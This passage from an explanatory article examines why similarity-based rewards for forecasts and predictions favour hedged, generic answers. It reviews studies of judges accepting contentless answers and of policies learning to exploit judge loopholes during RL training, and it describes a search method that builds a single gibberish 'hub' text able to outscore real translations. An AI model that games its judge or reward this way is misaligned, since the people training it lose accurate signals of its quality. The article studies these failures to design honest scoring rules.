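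Even so, the result removes one defence of similarity rewards, that a judge would mark down vague language. None of the four judges gave the vaguer versions a lower average score in any of the five datasets where Xu and colleagues tried this rewrite. A forecaster who is sure that the ceasefire will hold could therefore write that it "may broadly hold" without expecting a lower reward. Readers could not then tell that forecaster from one with real doubts.

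Prompted judges also rewarded shallow reports. Xu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write new texts from very little context, such as a paper's abstract, the opening of a news story or the bare question. On medical questions, these texts scored higher than the originals by 1.18 standard deviations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, 1.01 with GPT-5-mini, and 1.21 with Haiku judging its own writing. The gains with Sonnet and GPT-5-mini as judges were 0.69 and 0.51 on the long answers, and 0.28 and 0.12 on summaries. The medical figures may overstate the problem, because a capable model can answer many medical questions well from memory, and some of its answers may have been better than the originals. This is less of a concern for the summaries, since the model had seen only the headline and first paragraph. A forecaster with little information could similarly write something fluent and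 on topic that contains no particular knowledge.

Two *mutual-information scores*, which estimate how much a text reveals about its own reference compared with unrelated ones, did not rise significantly in any of the 30 tests. A third, which relies on a language model's word probabilities, rose significantly in seven. An insensitive score can also pass such tests, and one of the first two failed to fall in 15 of the 37 tests that removed information. The other failed to fall in only three, close to the best prompted judge's four. The first two scores both used Claude Haiku 4.5 to make their comparisons, so the same model was easy to manipulate as an ordinary judge but much more robust when it answered a different question.

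None of the seven datasets consists of forecasts. The writers could read the paper, article or question that the reference text was about, whereas forecasters write before the event. The rewrites were also fixed in advance. A score that withstands six kinds of rewrite may fail against another, and a paid forecaster can keep trying new ones until one works. Xu and colleagues call for tests in which an adversary searches for weaknesses this way. Their four judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better on the same rewrites.

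### What embeddings confuse

One weakness of embedding models is that they place texts on the same subject close together, which usually includes different answers to the same question. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "New York City" and "Los Angeles", which have similar embeddings although they are entirely different answers.

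That pair is an illustration, but Wang and colleagues report a related measurement in the same work. They have a small language model read a response and guess the instruction that produced it, then pick the best of four responses by how closely the guess matches the real instruction. With embedding similarity, the pick was correct 27.7% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from choosing at random. Simple word overlap reached 37.4%, and a 32-billion-parameter language model prompted to grade the similarity reached 31.8%. The embedding model was RoBERTa-Large, from 2019, so newer ones may do better. Word overlap may also have an advantage here because instructions are short and often depend on one exact name, as many forecasts do.

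Partial credit for wrong answers of the right type reduces the reward for knowing the right answer. Suppose ten cities are equally likely to host a summit and the judge scores any two different cities at 0.8. Someone who picks a city at random expects a score of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, so knowing the answer adds only 0.18. If different cities scored 0.2 against each other, knowing the answer would add 0.72.

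Negation is a more serious problem, because a forecast often depends on a single word. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited software that checks whether an AI agent's rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. The software was meant to flag any rewrite whose cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60, but it missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test, because none scored below 0.83. An instruction to withhold a trial drug from patients with chest tightness scored 0.96 against an instruction to administer it.

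The cause is partly how people write. Reversing a sentence's meaning usually changes a word or two, while restating it faithfully replaces most of its words. Frias compared reversals with restatements for 20 sentences in nine embedding set-ups. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the paraphrase scored higher 79% to 90% of the time with the two best models. So the better embeddings represent negation, but differences in wording can outweigh it. These are small tests by a single author, with ten pairs of sentences in each condition.

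Forecasts resemble both of Frias's comparisons. The drafts "the truce will hold" and "the truce will not hold" share about the same number of words with the eventual news summary, and a good embedding model should usually score the right one higher. But the reward for getting the direction right may be very small. Suppose the right draft scores 0.04 more than the wrong one, roughly the gap in the drug example. A forecaster who gives the truce a 60% chance of holding then gains only 0.6 × 0.04 − 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.008 on average by predicting that it will hold rather than that it won't. Any change of phrasing that reliably adds 0.01 would raise the average score by more.

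Hedged wording also changes embeddings very little. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) treats hedging as related to negation and retrains embedding models on examples of both. In Frias's audit, the software did worst when an instruction's obligation was weakened, such as from "must" to "should", or its quantities were changed. It nearly always rated these altered instructions as closer to the original than faithful rewordings were.

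*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as 20% and 5%. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Models built on large language models reached 56% and older designs 51%, and accuracy fell to chance with four-digit numbers. Comparing 20 with 15 is harder than recognising the same number in two texts, so a forecast that states the exact casualty figure might still get some credit for it. For a forecast with written odds, though, the result supports the earlier suspicion that changing the numbers would hardly affect the score, because a news summary contains no "70%" to match and the judge would have to work out what 70% implies.

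### Texts that are close to everything

Some texts have embeddings close to those of very many others. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) calls such points *hubs* and explains that neural networks tend to crowd embeddings into a narrow region, where a point near the centre is close to all the rest. A forecaster can exploit a hub by submitting the same text whatever the question. Let $M$ be the average embedding of the outcome texts across all questions. As with middling answers to a single question, the fixed text that earns the most from a cosine judge is the one whose embedding points most nearly along $M$.

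If two unrelated outcome texts have an average cosine of 0.5, $M$ has length about $\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71$. A forecaster with no knowledge of the world could then earn about 0.5 per question by submitting a randomly chosen old news summary, or about 0.71 by submitting a text whose embedding points exactly along $M$.

A hub, meaning a text that is similar to almost all others, may not exist. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a central point is the nearest neighbour of almost all others under cosine distance. It notes that real texts form separate clusters by topic, which weakens the effect because the overall centre may lie in none of the clusters. If an agency asked only about ceasefires, most of its outcome texts would be in one cluster, and a hub would be easier to find than if it asked about elections, epidemics and football.

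The clearest demonstration comes from machine translation. In *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025) attacked COMET, a trained measure that scores a translation by comparing its embedding with those of the source sentence and a human translation. They searched for the best-scoring point in embedding space, used another model to find a text with roughly that embedding, and then replaced its words one at a time with whatever raised the score. They tuned each text on one year's test sentences and tried it on the next year's.

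| English to Japanese | COMET score |
|---|---|
| Real translations by a small model | 71.4 |
| Best point in embedding space, with no text attached | 91.1 |
| Natural-looking sentence decoded from that point | 61.3 |
| The same sentence after word-by-word search | 79.1 |

A single meaningless string, submitted for every sentence, outscored real translations. The margin was smaller for English to German, at 67.8 to 66.0. The natural-looking Japanese sentence scored ten points below the real translations, and only the gibberish produced by the search outscored them. On a measure of shared characters, the string scored 2.7 against 21.4 for the real translations, so a second, simpler check would have detected it. *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that compares images with text, where one text matched or beat human-written captions on many images.

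If a person submitted gibberish forecasts to an aid agency, the agency would notice and not pay them again. In training, gibberish might raise the reward before anyone reads the forecasts, although a KL penalty would strongly discourage text that the reference model almost never writes.

### Paying for the reporter's habits

Even a perfect judge compares the forecast with one particular account of the event. Let $\omega$ be the event and $R(o\mid\omega)$ the probability that the reporter writes the text $o$ after it. The forecaster then expects

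$$u(t)=\sum_\omega q(\omega)\sum_o R(o\mid\omega)\,s(t,o).$$

The agency wants to know the belief $q(\omega)$, but the best text also depends on $R$, the reporter's habits of emphasis, length and phrasing.

Unpredictable choices by the reporter make the payment noisy without favouring any particular forecast. If they move each score up or down by about 0.1, an agency needs around 100 questions to estimate a forecaster's average to within 0.02, and good and mediocre forecasters may differ by no more than that. Risk-averse forecasters will want more money to take part. In GRPO, all the answers in a group are scored against the same outcome text, so an answer that happens to share the reporter's phrasing gets reinforced, along with whatever it said about the event. These accidental matches should cancel out over enough questions.

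Predictable habits do not average out across questions. Suppose the agency's summaries always open with the number of dead, then name the mediator and end with aid deliveries. A forecaster who copies that pattern scores higher on every question and can beat someone who knows the conflict better but writes in a different style. A model trained on thousands of such summaries will learn to imitate wire copy at least partly because doing so raises its score.

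No one seems to have measured this effect on forecasts directly, but Frias's comparisons suggest that it could be large. In the drug example, a reversal lowered the score by 0.04. If a faithful restatement lowered it by 2.6 times as much, the low end of Frias's range, the loss would be about 0.10. A forecaster who matched the reporter's wording but got the event backwards would then lose less than one who got the event right in different words. This is an extreme case, because real forecasts rarely match a news summary that closely.

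Length has a similar effect. A one-line forecast can match little of a 400-word summary, so the forecaster has a reason to add paragraphs of likely detail about places, officials and statements. Filler seems less useful, since it raised the prompted judges' scores in only 7 of 28 tests.

The payer can compare each forecast with accounts of the event by several reporters, which reduces the influence of any one author but not of conventions they all share. A language model could also rewrite the forecast and the accounts in a common style before the comparison. Xu and colleagues did something similar for the mutual-information score that relies on word probabilities, but rephrasing still raised that score slightly on conference reviews, by 0.07 standard deviations.

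### Predicting which loopholes training will find

Judges have sometimes accepted answers with no content, even when they could see the correct reference answer. A judge may have hundreds of weaknesses, but a model in training can exploit only those it comes across. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked whether one can predict which weaknesses a model will exploit first.

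Their idea is that reinforcement learning needs two things before it can strengthen a bad habit. The policy has to produce the pattern, and the judge has to reward it. They therefore multiply how often the starting policy writes a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, and call the product the pattern's *exposure*. With 256 answers per training step, they express it as the expected number of rewarded answers per step:

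$$\text{exposure}=256\times\Pr(\text{policy writes the pattern})\times\Pr(\text{judge accepts it}).$$

In one run, the policy exploited a pattern that it wrote in 2.1% of its answers and that the judge accepted 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. An audit of the judge alone would have pointed to another pattern, which the judge accepted 90% of the time, but the policy wrote that one in only 0.6% of its answers, for an exposure of 1.4.

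Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using GRPO with the judge's verdict as the only reward. They tracked 14 kinds of contentless or manipulative answer. The untrained model produced these only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers first planted them in a short round of fine-tuning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples, and the researchers rotated these shares between runs so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

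The 36 main runs used seven judges, and the policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Choosing the pattern with the highest acceptance rate from the judge would have been right in 6 of the 12, and choosing the pattern the policy produced most often would have been right in 2. In six further runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures ranked them differently. Their recorded predictions were right about the pattern in all six runs, and the range of training steps they predicted always included the start of exploitation. In four more runs, they blocked one pattern by rule. Predictions based on exposure were right about which pattern the policy would exploit first in three of these runs, and predictions based on the acceptance rate were right in none.

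Exposure has a smaller advantage over the acceptance rate alone when the task is to tell all exploited patterns from all unexploited ones. In the 24 core runs, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the acceptance rate. So auditing the judge alone is already informative, and sampling from the policy mainly helps identify which flaw the policy will exploit first.

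Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO compares answers within a group, so an undeserved reward has a large effect when few other answers earn one. An accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. Open-ended forecasting questions are often hard in this sense, at least when the judge rarely gives high scores. Generous partial credit would reduce the effect.

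Judges that were accurate on ordinary answers could still be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was easier to exploit than the one with 93.3%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in one. Larger or newer judges were not reliably harder to exploit either. A judge with 35 billion parameters, released in 2026, accepted one contentless answer on about 85% of problems, while another 2026 model from the same family accepted none of the answer patterns tested on more than 1.5%. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, also found that a judge's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness in training. With the stronger of their two judges, training on ratings from 0 to 10 produced better models than training on true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, although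 the ratings agreed less often with reference labels. They suggest that the finer scale helped because fewer answers tied.

Developers should therefore test the judge together with the model they intend to train. They can sample several thousand of the model's answers and estimate how often features that the judge overrates occur. Fixing the worst flaw may not be enough, because in the blocked runs the policy then exploited another. The initial frequencies also don't fully predict what the policy will exploit, since in several runs a pattern with a higher acceptance rate later displaced the first one.

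The study covers one small model, one subject and patterns that the researchers knew about because they had planted them. Its judges also gave yes-or-no verdicts, whereas similarity rewards are graded. A variant of the exposure score could work with graded rewards. It multiplies a pattern's frequency by how far its reward exceeds the average, in standard deviations. In the core runs, it separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than the exposure score did, at 99.3%.

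By that measure, a forecasting model seems much more likely to learn vague wording and the style of news reports than a meaningless hub text. Language models already write vague, polished sentences, which training can reinforce, but they would almost never produce the right string of gibberish by chance. People don't have to rely on chance, because a forecaster with access to the judge can run a search like the one Deguchi and colleagues used, or read about a loophole someone else has found, and use it on the next question.

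## What happened when models were trained to match the real outcome?

Several research groups have trained language models with similarity rewards and compared them with models trained on other rewards. These models predicted what an agent would see after its next action, or what a person would say next in a conversation, rather than news events. The setup is otherwise the same as in the ceasefire example.

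The experiments differ in how uncertain the outcome is. The next event in a simulated kitchen is often almost certain, so the model has little uncertainty to hedge against, whereas the same person could write many different replies in a Reddit thread.

### Predicting a simulated world

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained a language model to predict the consequences of its own actions. One of the two test environments was ALFWorld, a text-only household simulation. The model might have to find a knife and put it on a side table. When it chooses the action "go to countertop 1", the program lists the things on that countertop.

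The researchers let the model act in the simulation and recorded each action with the text that followed it. They then showed the model the history and the action, and had it reason and predict the text that would follow. The reward was 1 if the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the predicted and real texts was above 0.8, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then reinforced the successful predictions. The researchers removed most of the examples that were too easy to predict. After training, they measured how often the agent completed its household tasks, which this training had never rewarded.

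For comparison, the researchers replaced the embedding model with a prompted 235-billion-parameter language model, which gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a grade between 0 and 1. They repeated the experiment on τ²-Bench, where the agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated user and calling software tools.

| Reward for predicting what comes next | Tasks completed, ALFWorld | Tasks completed, τ²-Bench |
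|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Language model judge, yes or no | 14.5% | 31.3% |
| Language model judge, graded | 3.6% | 33.7% |
| No training | 13.0% | 31.9% |

Training with the graded judge made the agent much worse on ALFWorld, while training with the embedding reward more than doubled its success rate. An agent trained on the same data but rewarded only for correct formatting reached just 15.1%, so most of the gain came from learning to predict.

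An example in the paper's appendix shows how the prompted judge failed. The agent, about to walk to a countertop, predicted that the next text would describe what was on the countertop or mention anything special about it. The real text listed an apple, bread, knives, a potato and other items. The judge gave the prediction full marks, although its instructions reserved them for predictions that contained all the important information. The prediction was an extreme form of hedging, since it would be true of any countertop. The judge in this example had to answer yes or no, so removing partial credit did not stop it from rewarding hedging.

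The embedding reward agreed better with human judgment. Two annotators, who did not know which model had written each prediction, accepted only those that contained everything the agent needed for its task. Training raised the share they accepted from 11% to 67% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% on τ²-Bench. The trained model was right 76% of the time on ALFWorld and 74% on τ²-Bench by the reward's standard, so the reward somewhat overstated accuracy, but most of the improvement was real.

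The comparison on τ²-Bench is less clear than it looks in the table. About 60% of the texts the model has to predict there are replies from software tools, and the researchers scored those by shared word sequences because embeddings barely change when a field is missing. When they used embeddings throughout, the agent completed 34.7% of tasks, one point more than with the graded judge, whose results varied by about four points between runs. Only ALFWorld therefore provides strong evidence that embeddings work better than prompted judges.

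ALFWorld is also the more predictable of the two. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict textual environments, cites a study in which fine-tuned models predicted the next state correctly about 99% of the time in ALFWorld and a similar simulation. Predictions fail mainly for places the agent has not yet visited. For one unseen countertop, the trained model predicted a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The real one held butter knives, sponges, forks, a mug, a spatula, a spoon and several bottles. The model listed what kitchen countertops usually hold, which is the typical answer that a similarity reward favours. The list was useful to the agent, which mainly needs predictions of where knives are likely to be.

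The simulated users of τ²-Bench are harder to predict. The researchers call the users' replies "highly non-deterministic" and lowered the required cosine similarity for them to 0.6. They also warn that a much looser threshold encourages generic descriptions, which is to be expected because the threshold determines which text is the best answer.

In one example, the trained model's reasoning included uncertainty that its prediction left out. The agent was about to tell a user how to check some phone settings. The model's reasoning included the possibilities that the user would find the settings correct, find them wrong or fail to find them at all, and it described the exact reply as unknown. The model then predicted a single reply, in which the settings were correct and the messages still failed to send. That was close to what the user said. However, the reward gives the model no reason to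 list all the possibilities in its reasoning or to weigh them correctly.

### Predicting what a person will say

In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write what a particular person would say in response to a news video, book, political blog post or email. Their benchmark contains 216,000 real responses from 26,000 people.

Their ideal score treats a response as a set of features, such as disagreement with a policy or sympathy for its victims. It counts mismatches, which are features that appear in either the prediction or the real response but not both. The best prediction has the fewest mismatches on average. If a feature has probability $p_j$ of appearing in the real response, including it causes a mismatch with probability $1-p_j$, and leaving it out causes one with probability $p_j$. The best prediction therefore includes exactly the features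 that are more likely than not to appear.

That rule can produce a forecast of something impossible. Suppose a forecaster knows that exactly two of three towns will come under fire, and thinks each pair is equally likely. Each town then has a two-thirds chance of coming under fire. A forecast that names all three towns will always have one mismatch. A forecast that names two has a one-third chance of picking the right pair and having no mismatches. Otherwise it has two, so the average is 1.33. The forecaster therefore expects the fewest mismatches from naming all three towns, even though they know that only two will come under fire.

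A language model judge gave each response a score meant to follow this ideal. The untrained model, reasoning before it answered, averaged 8.4 out of 100. Training on the similarity score alone raised the average to 10.4. Wu and colleagues think the gain was small because the model cannot learn from a single number what it got right. For example, a response with the right emotion but the wrong stance may score the same as one with the right stance but the wrong emotion.

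HumanLM, the paper's own method, also makes the model state the person's stance, emotion, goals and other attitudes, and rewards each statement separately. It reached 13.2. The judge scored several statements side by side, because a judge that sees one at a time may give full marks both to "direct, without explanation" and to a more exact description of sarcasm aimed at politicians. Side-by-side scoring favors a specific statement over a vague one when both are right, but it doesn't help a specific statement that is wrong, so an unsure model may still do better with a vague one.

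Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to respond to a Reddit post and then compare their response with three simulated versions. HumanLM's version was closest for 41.4% of them, the untrained model's for 30.6% and the similarity-trained model's for 27.9%. The similarity-trained model had scored higher than the untrained one with the judge, but these results give no sign that people found its responses closer to their own. The gap between the two models is three people, which is too small to show that similarity training did harm.

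### Rewarding replies that pass for the real one

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this similarity reward with two others. One is based on the log-probability the model gives to the real reply. For the other, which they call a Turing reward, a judge sees the user's earlier messages, the real reply and the model's reply. The judge rates from 1 to 7 which reply the user is more likely to have written, where 7 means the model's reply. All three versions started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which the researchers had already fine-tuned on real replies.

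The tests used chatbot conversations and Reddit discussions. In the human test, 360 participants read a user's history and tried to pick that user's real reply from a pair containing it and the model's reply. The table shows how often they picked the model's.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on real replies only | 49% | 41% |
| Followed by the similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
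| Followed by the Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

The Turing reward did significantly better than the similarity reward on chat, but the difference on Reddit was well within what chance could produce. Wang and colleagues left the log-probability reward out of the human test because it had already done worse than the other two when a language model was the evaluator.

Training for similarity also gave no advantage on similarity itself, since the Turing-trained model's replies were about as similar to the real ones. Neither model came close to predicting the real replies. One version of the Turing-trained model averaged a similarity of 4.7 out of 100 on chat and 3.3 on Reddit. Both models did much better, at about 32 and 31, when users wanted help with a specific task, perhaps because such users are easier to predict.

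GPT-5, which had no special training for this task, scored notably high on similarity on Reddit. Its replies were long and heavily hedged, and evaluators could easily tell them from a real user's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the long replies happened to cover more of the real user's points. The judge had instructions to deduct marks for extra content, but these did not cancel the advantage. The researchers' reinforcement learning penalized replies much longer or shorter than the real one, which may explain why the similarity-trained model did not learn to write like GPT-5.

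### Is the Turing reward proper?

An ideal imitator would write each reply as often as the real user does. The Turing reward as used here does not favour this, even though it rewards being indistinguishable from the user. The judge rates each of the model's replies separately, so the expected reward is linear in the policy's reply probabilities, as it is for a similarity reward. The policy that maximises this reward always writes the reply that the judge rates most convincing.

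The human test on chat gives some evidence that the Turing-trained model didn't match the user's full range of replies. When people compared its reply with the user's real one, they picked the model's as the real one 57% of the time, with a margin of error of five points. A perfect imitator would be picked 50% of the time, because nobody could tell the two replies apart. Real people sometimes say untypical things. In one published example, the user abruptly changed the subject, while every model stayed on it. A model that matched the user's full range would sometimes change the subject too, and would lose some comparisons as a result.

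Wang and colleagues saw a stronger form of this problem in early runs, where the model learned to write replies that the judge rated as far more human than the real ones. In response, they capped ratings at 5. But a rating of 4 means the two replies are tied, so the model still gets a higher reward when its reply seems slightly more human than the real one.

A judge that tracked how often the model gives each answer could remove the incentive to always give the most common one. Suppose a user answers a question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, and the model always says "yes". A judge that sees one pair of replies at a time and knows nothing about the model has no reason to suspect the model's reply. A judge that knows the model always says "yes" can identify the human whenever the replies differ, which happens 40% of the time, and must guess otherwise, so it is right 70% of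 the time. If the model instead says "yes" 60% of the time, the two possible mismatches are equally common and even the best judge is right only half the time, whereas any other frequency lets the judge do better.

The model can make its predictions fully indistinguishable from real outcomes to such a judge only by predicting each outcome as often as it actually occurs. Rewarding indistinguishability can therefore encourage honest forecasts. But the judge has to learn how often the model currently predicts each outcome and keep updating as those frequencies change. To judge ceasefire forecasts, it would have to compare many predictions with many results, because a single forecast can't show that the model always predicts peace.

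### What the judge counts

A similarity reward can also fail because of what it leaves out of the comparison. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers and critique them, rewarding critiques that resembled those of human reviewers. They first tested several similarity measures on 49 critiques they had labelled as sound or unsound. The most accurate was recall, the share of the human's points that the model also made, which classified 46 correctly. But they trained with F1, which also penalizes points the human didn't make, partly because recall tended to cause reward hacking.

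A model can raise its recall by adding points, because an extra point never lowers it. Precision, the share of the model's own points that match, has the opposite weakness, because the model can keep it high by making only its safest points. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. To see how each measure would affect a forecaster, suppose a news summary will report three events. The forecaster is certain of one and knows that the other two will come from a list of nine, all equally likely.

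| Forecast | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the certain event | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| All ten possible events | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The long list scores higher on recall, the single safe event scores higher on precision, and the safe event scores only slightly higher on F1. The forecaster can't improve any of the three scores by adding that each of the nine events has a 22% chance.

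*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trained a model to write detailed descriptions of images, reports the opposite of padding. When a judge gave each description an overall score from 0 to 10, the model quickly learned to make fewer false claims by writing less and leaving out more of the image's content. The researchers then had the judge list the specific differences between the model's description and a reference, check each one against the image, and count errors and omissions separately. This gave them more control over the balance between errors and omissions.

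It also created a new temptation, since a model can avoid definite errors by writing "possibly" or "A or B". They countered this in two ways. The judge's instructions treat hedging as an error whenever the image is clear, and a separate formula reduces the reward:

$$R\;\leftarrow\;R\,\exp\!\bigl(-c\,\max(0,\;n_{\text{amb}}-n_{\text{free}})\bigr).$$

Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of ambiguous phrases, $n_{\text{free}}$ is an allowance that depends on the length of the description, and $c$ sets the size of the penalty.

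Penalizing vague descriptions works for images because the answer is in front of the model, so vagueness usually shows a lack of care. But a forecaster who writes "either the truce holds or full war resumes" may be describing their belief exactly. The same penalty would punish that forecaster for honesty and push them to pick a side. It would need to separate avoidable vagueness from real uncertainty, which requires knowing what the forecaster believes.

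An embedding reward may need a second check even when the meaning of a good output is almost fixed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an embedding reward to improve a model's Tibetan translations and headlines. Their embedding model covered several languages, so it could give a high score to an output that mixed them. They added a separate reward for writing in the right script. Language model judges then preferred the model's headlines to those produced after ordinary fine-tuning. The source text largely determines a good translation or headline, so this success is more like the one on ALFWorld than success at forecasting.

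### Judging a prediction by what one would do

A different kind of reward would depend on whether an agent acts the same after reading the prediction as it would after seeing what really happened. Li and colleagues list this "behavior preservation" among the standards researchers now use to evaluate predicted environments, along with single-step accuracy, consistency over many steps and usefulness to the agent. Such a reward would ignore differences in wording that don't change the agent's decisions. It would penalize a prediction that puts the knife in the wrong room, but not one that names the wrong brand of soap.

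Let $a(t)$ be the action the agent would take after seeing the text $t$. Suppose a prediction $t$ earns a reward of 1 if $a(t)=a(o)$, where $o$ is the real outcome, and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is the probability that the real outcome will lead to the same action, so the best prediction is any text for which $a(t)$ is the most likely value of $a(o)$.

In the first ceasefire example, the forecaster gave peace and war a 45% chance each and sporadic fighting 10%. If the aid agency would send its convoys in peace or sporadic fighting and hold them back in war, forecasts of peace and sporadic fighting each earn 0.55 on average, and a forecast of war earns 0.45. Because peace and sporadic fighting lead to the same decision, the reward no longer favors a forecast of sporadic fighting over one of peace, but it doesn't discourage that middling forecast either.

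The reward can also lead the agency to a worse decision. With a 45% chance of war, the agency might want to keep the convoys on standby near the border, but it would never do so if the forecast described one definite outcome. The agency needs the probabilities to choose well, and this reward gives the forecaster no reason to supply them.

### Did the spread of answers match the spread of outcomes?

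The experiments so far mainly measure task success, similarity and human-likeness. None of these measures shows whether a model that thinks an outcome has a 30% chance predicts it 30% of the time, or conveys that chance in some other way. Wu and colleagues name diversity as a subject for future work.

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next turn in everyday conversations. For the similarity reward, a judge gave each prediction up to 2 points in total for matching the real reply's meaning and covering its information. They then measured the average log-probability that each trained model gave to real replies it had not seen, which amounts to grading the models with the log score, a strictly proper scoring rule. A drop of 1 in log-probability means dividing the probability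 by about 2.7.

| Training | Average log-probability of real replies | Preferred to the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Similarity reward, without reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Similarity reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on real replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability reward, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The similarity reward rose throughout training, to about 1.4 for the model that answered directly and 1.8 for the one that reasoned first. The model that reasoned first gave the real replies a far lower probability than the other did, despite its higher reward. Two annotators compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, and the similarity-trained models won none of the comparisons.

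The models had learned to write long, agreeable replies that repeated what the other speaker had said and asked needless questions. Language models already tend to do these things, so the result fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that training exploits patterns the model already produces. Some replies also hedged by giving several possible answers, with the alternatives in parentheses. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out the simpler tricks and tried a reward based on length, but the model learned others.

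The judge caused part of the problem. It was a copy of the small model being trained, and the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was too expensive to use in training. A better judge would probably have prevented the worst of the damage. But the reward would still have been highest for a single best reply, and the KL penalty was too weak to keep the model's answers varied.

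The two studies of conversation got different results with the log-probability reward. It gave Gandhi and colleagues their best results, but Wang and colleagues, in their comparison with Turing rewards, found that it did worse than the similarity reward. Gandhi and colleagues also trained the model directly to raise the probability of the real reply, a step that Wang and colleagues dropped because it made training less stable. One study's main test was the probability of real replies, while the other's was how convincing a single generated reply looked. A model can have well-matched probabilities and still write an unconvincing reply when it draws one at random.

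Even the log-probability results do not show whether a similarity reward distorts a model's beliefs about events. A model that always writes long, polite sentences will give a low probability to "No, it's broken", even if it is nearly certain that the thing is broken. The fall to −10.2 therefore reflects both changes in style and changes in what the model expects people to mean. To separate the two, researchers would have to sample many predictions for the same situation, group them by meaning, and compare each group's share of the predictions with how often that outcome occurs.

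τ²-Bench would make this fairly easy, because its users are themselves language models. Researchers could replay the same conversation a hundred times, count how often the user reports that the phone settings were correct, and compare that figure with a hundred predictions from the trained model. If the user said so 60 times and the model predicted it 100 times, the reward would have taught the model to hide its doubts. A test on news forecasts would have to pool many questions that looked about equally uncertain beforehand.

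## Can a similarity measure be turned into a proper scoring rule?

A plain similarity reward favours a single text because the judge scores one answer at a time. A *kernel score* takes all of a forecaster's answers together. The forecaster reports a distribution of texts, and the payer rewards those texts for resembling the outcome and charges them for resembling one another. Let $p(t)$ be the probability that the report gives to text $t$. When the outcome text is $o$, the forecaster receives

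$$S(p,o)=\sum_t p(t)\,s(t,o)-\frac12\sum_{t}\sum_{t'}p(t)\,p(t')\,s(t,t').$$

The first term is the average similarity between the outcome and an answer drawn from the report. The second is half the average similarity between two answers drawn independently from the report. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one text, the two draws are always identical, so the second term subtracts 0.5 from the score.

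In the ceasefire example, the forecaster gives peace (A) and war (B) a 45% chance each and sporadic fighting (C) a 10% chance. The judge rates the similarity between A and B at 0.2, and between C and either of them at 0.6.

| Report | Average similarity to the outcome | Charge | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% A, 45% B, 10% C (the belief) | 0.604 | 0.302 | 0.302 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
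| One third each | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.291 |
| All on C | 0.640 | 0.500 | 0.140 |
| All on A | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

Answering "sporadic fighting", which was best under the plain reward, now earns less than half as much as the honest report. The incentive to avoid small distortions is much weaker. Leaving out the 10% chance of sporadic fighting lowers the reward by only 0.002. If each reward varied by about 0.1 for unrelated reasons, an agency would need about 2,500 questions before that gap equalled one standard error.

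### Why the honest report earns the most

Write $K$ for the table of the judge's scores, with a row and a column for every text. The expression $p^\top Kq$ then stands for the average similarity between a text drawn from the report $p$ and one drawn from the belief $q$. If the judge gives a pair the same score whichever text comes first, the expected payment is

$$p^\top Kq-\tfrac12\,p^\top Kp=\tfrac12\,q^\top Kq-\tfrac12\,(p-q)^\top K\,(p-q).$$

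The step completes the square, as in the earlier Brier calculation. The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second term is zero for an honest report, so honesty is best as long as $(p-q)^\top K(p-q)$ is never negative.

A similarity meets this condition if it is a *positive definite kernel*, which means that

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{t'} a(t)\,a(t')\,s(t,t')\ge 0$$

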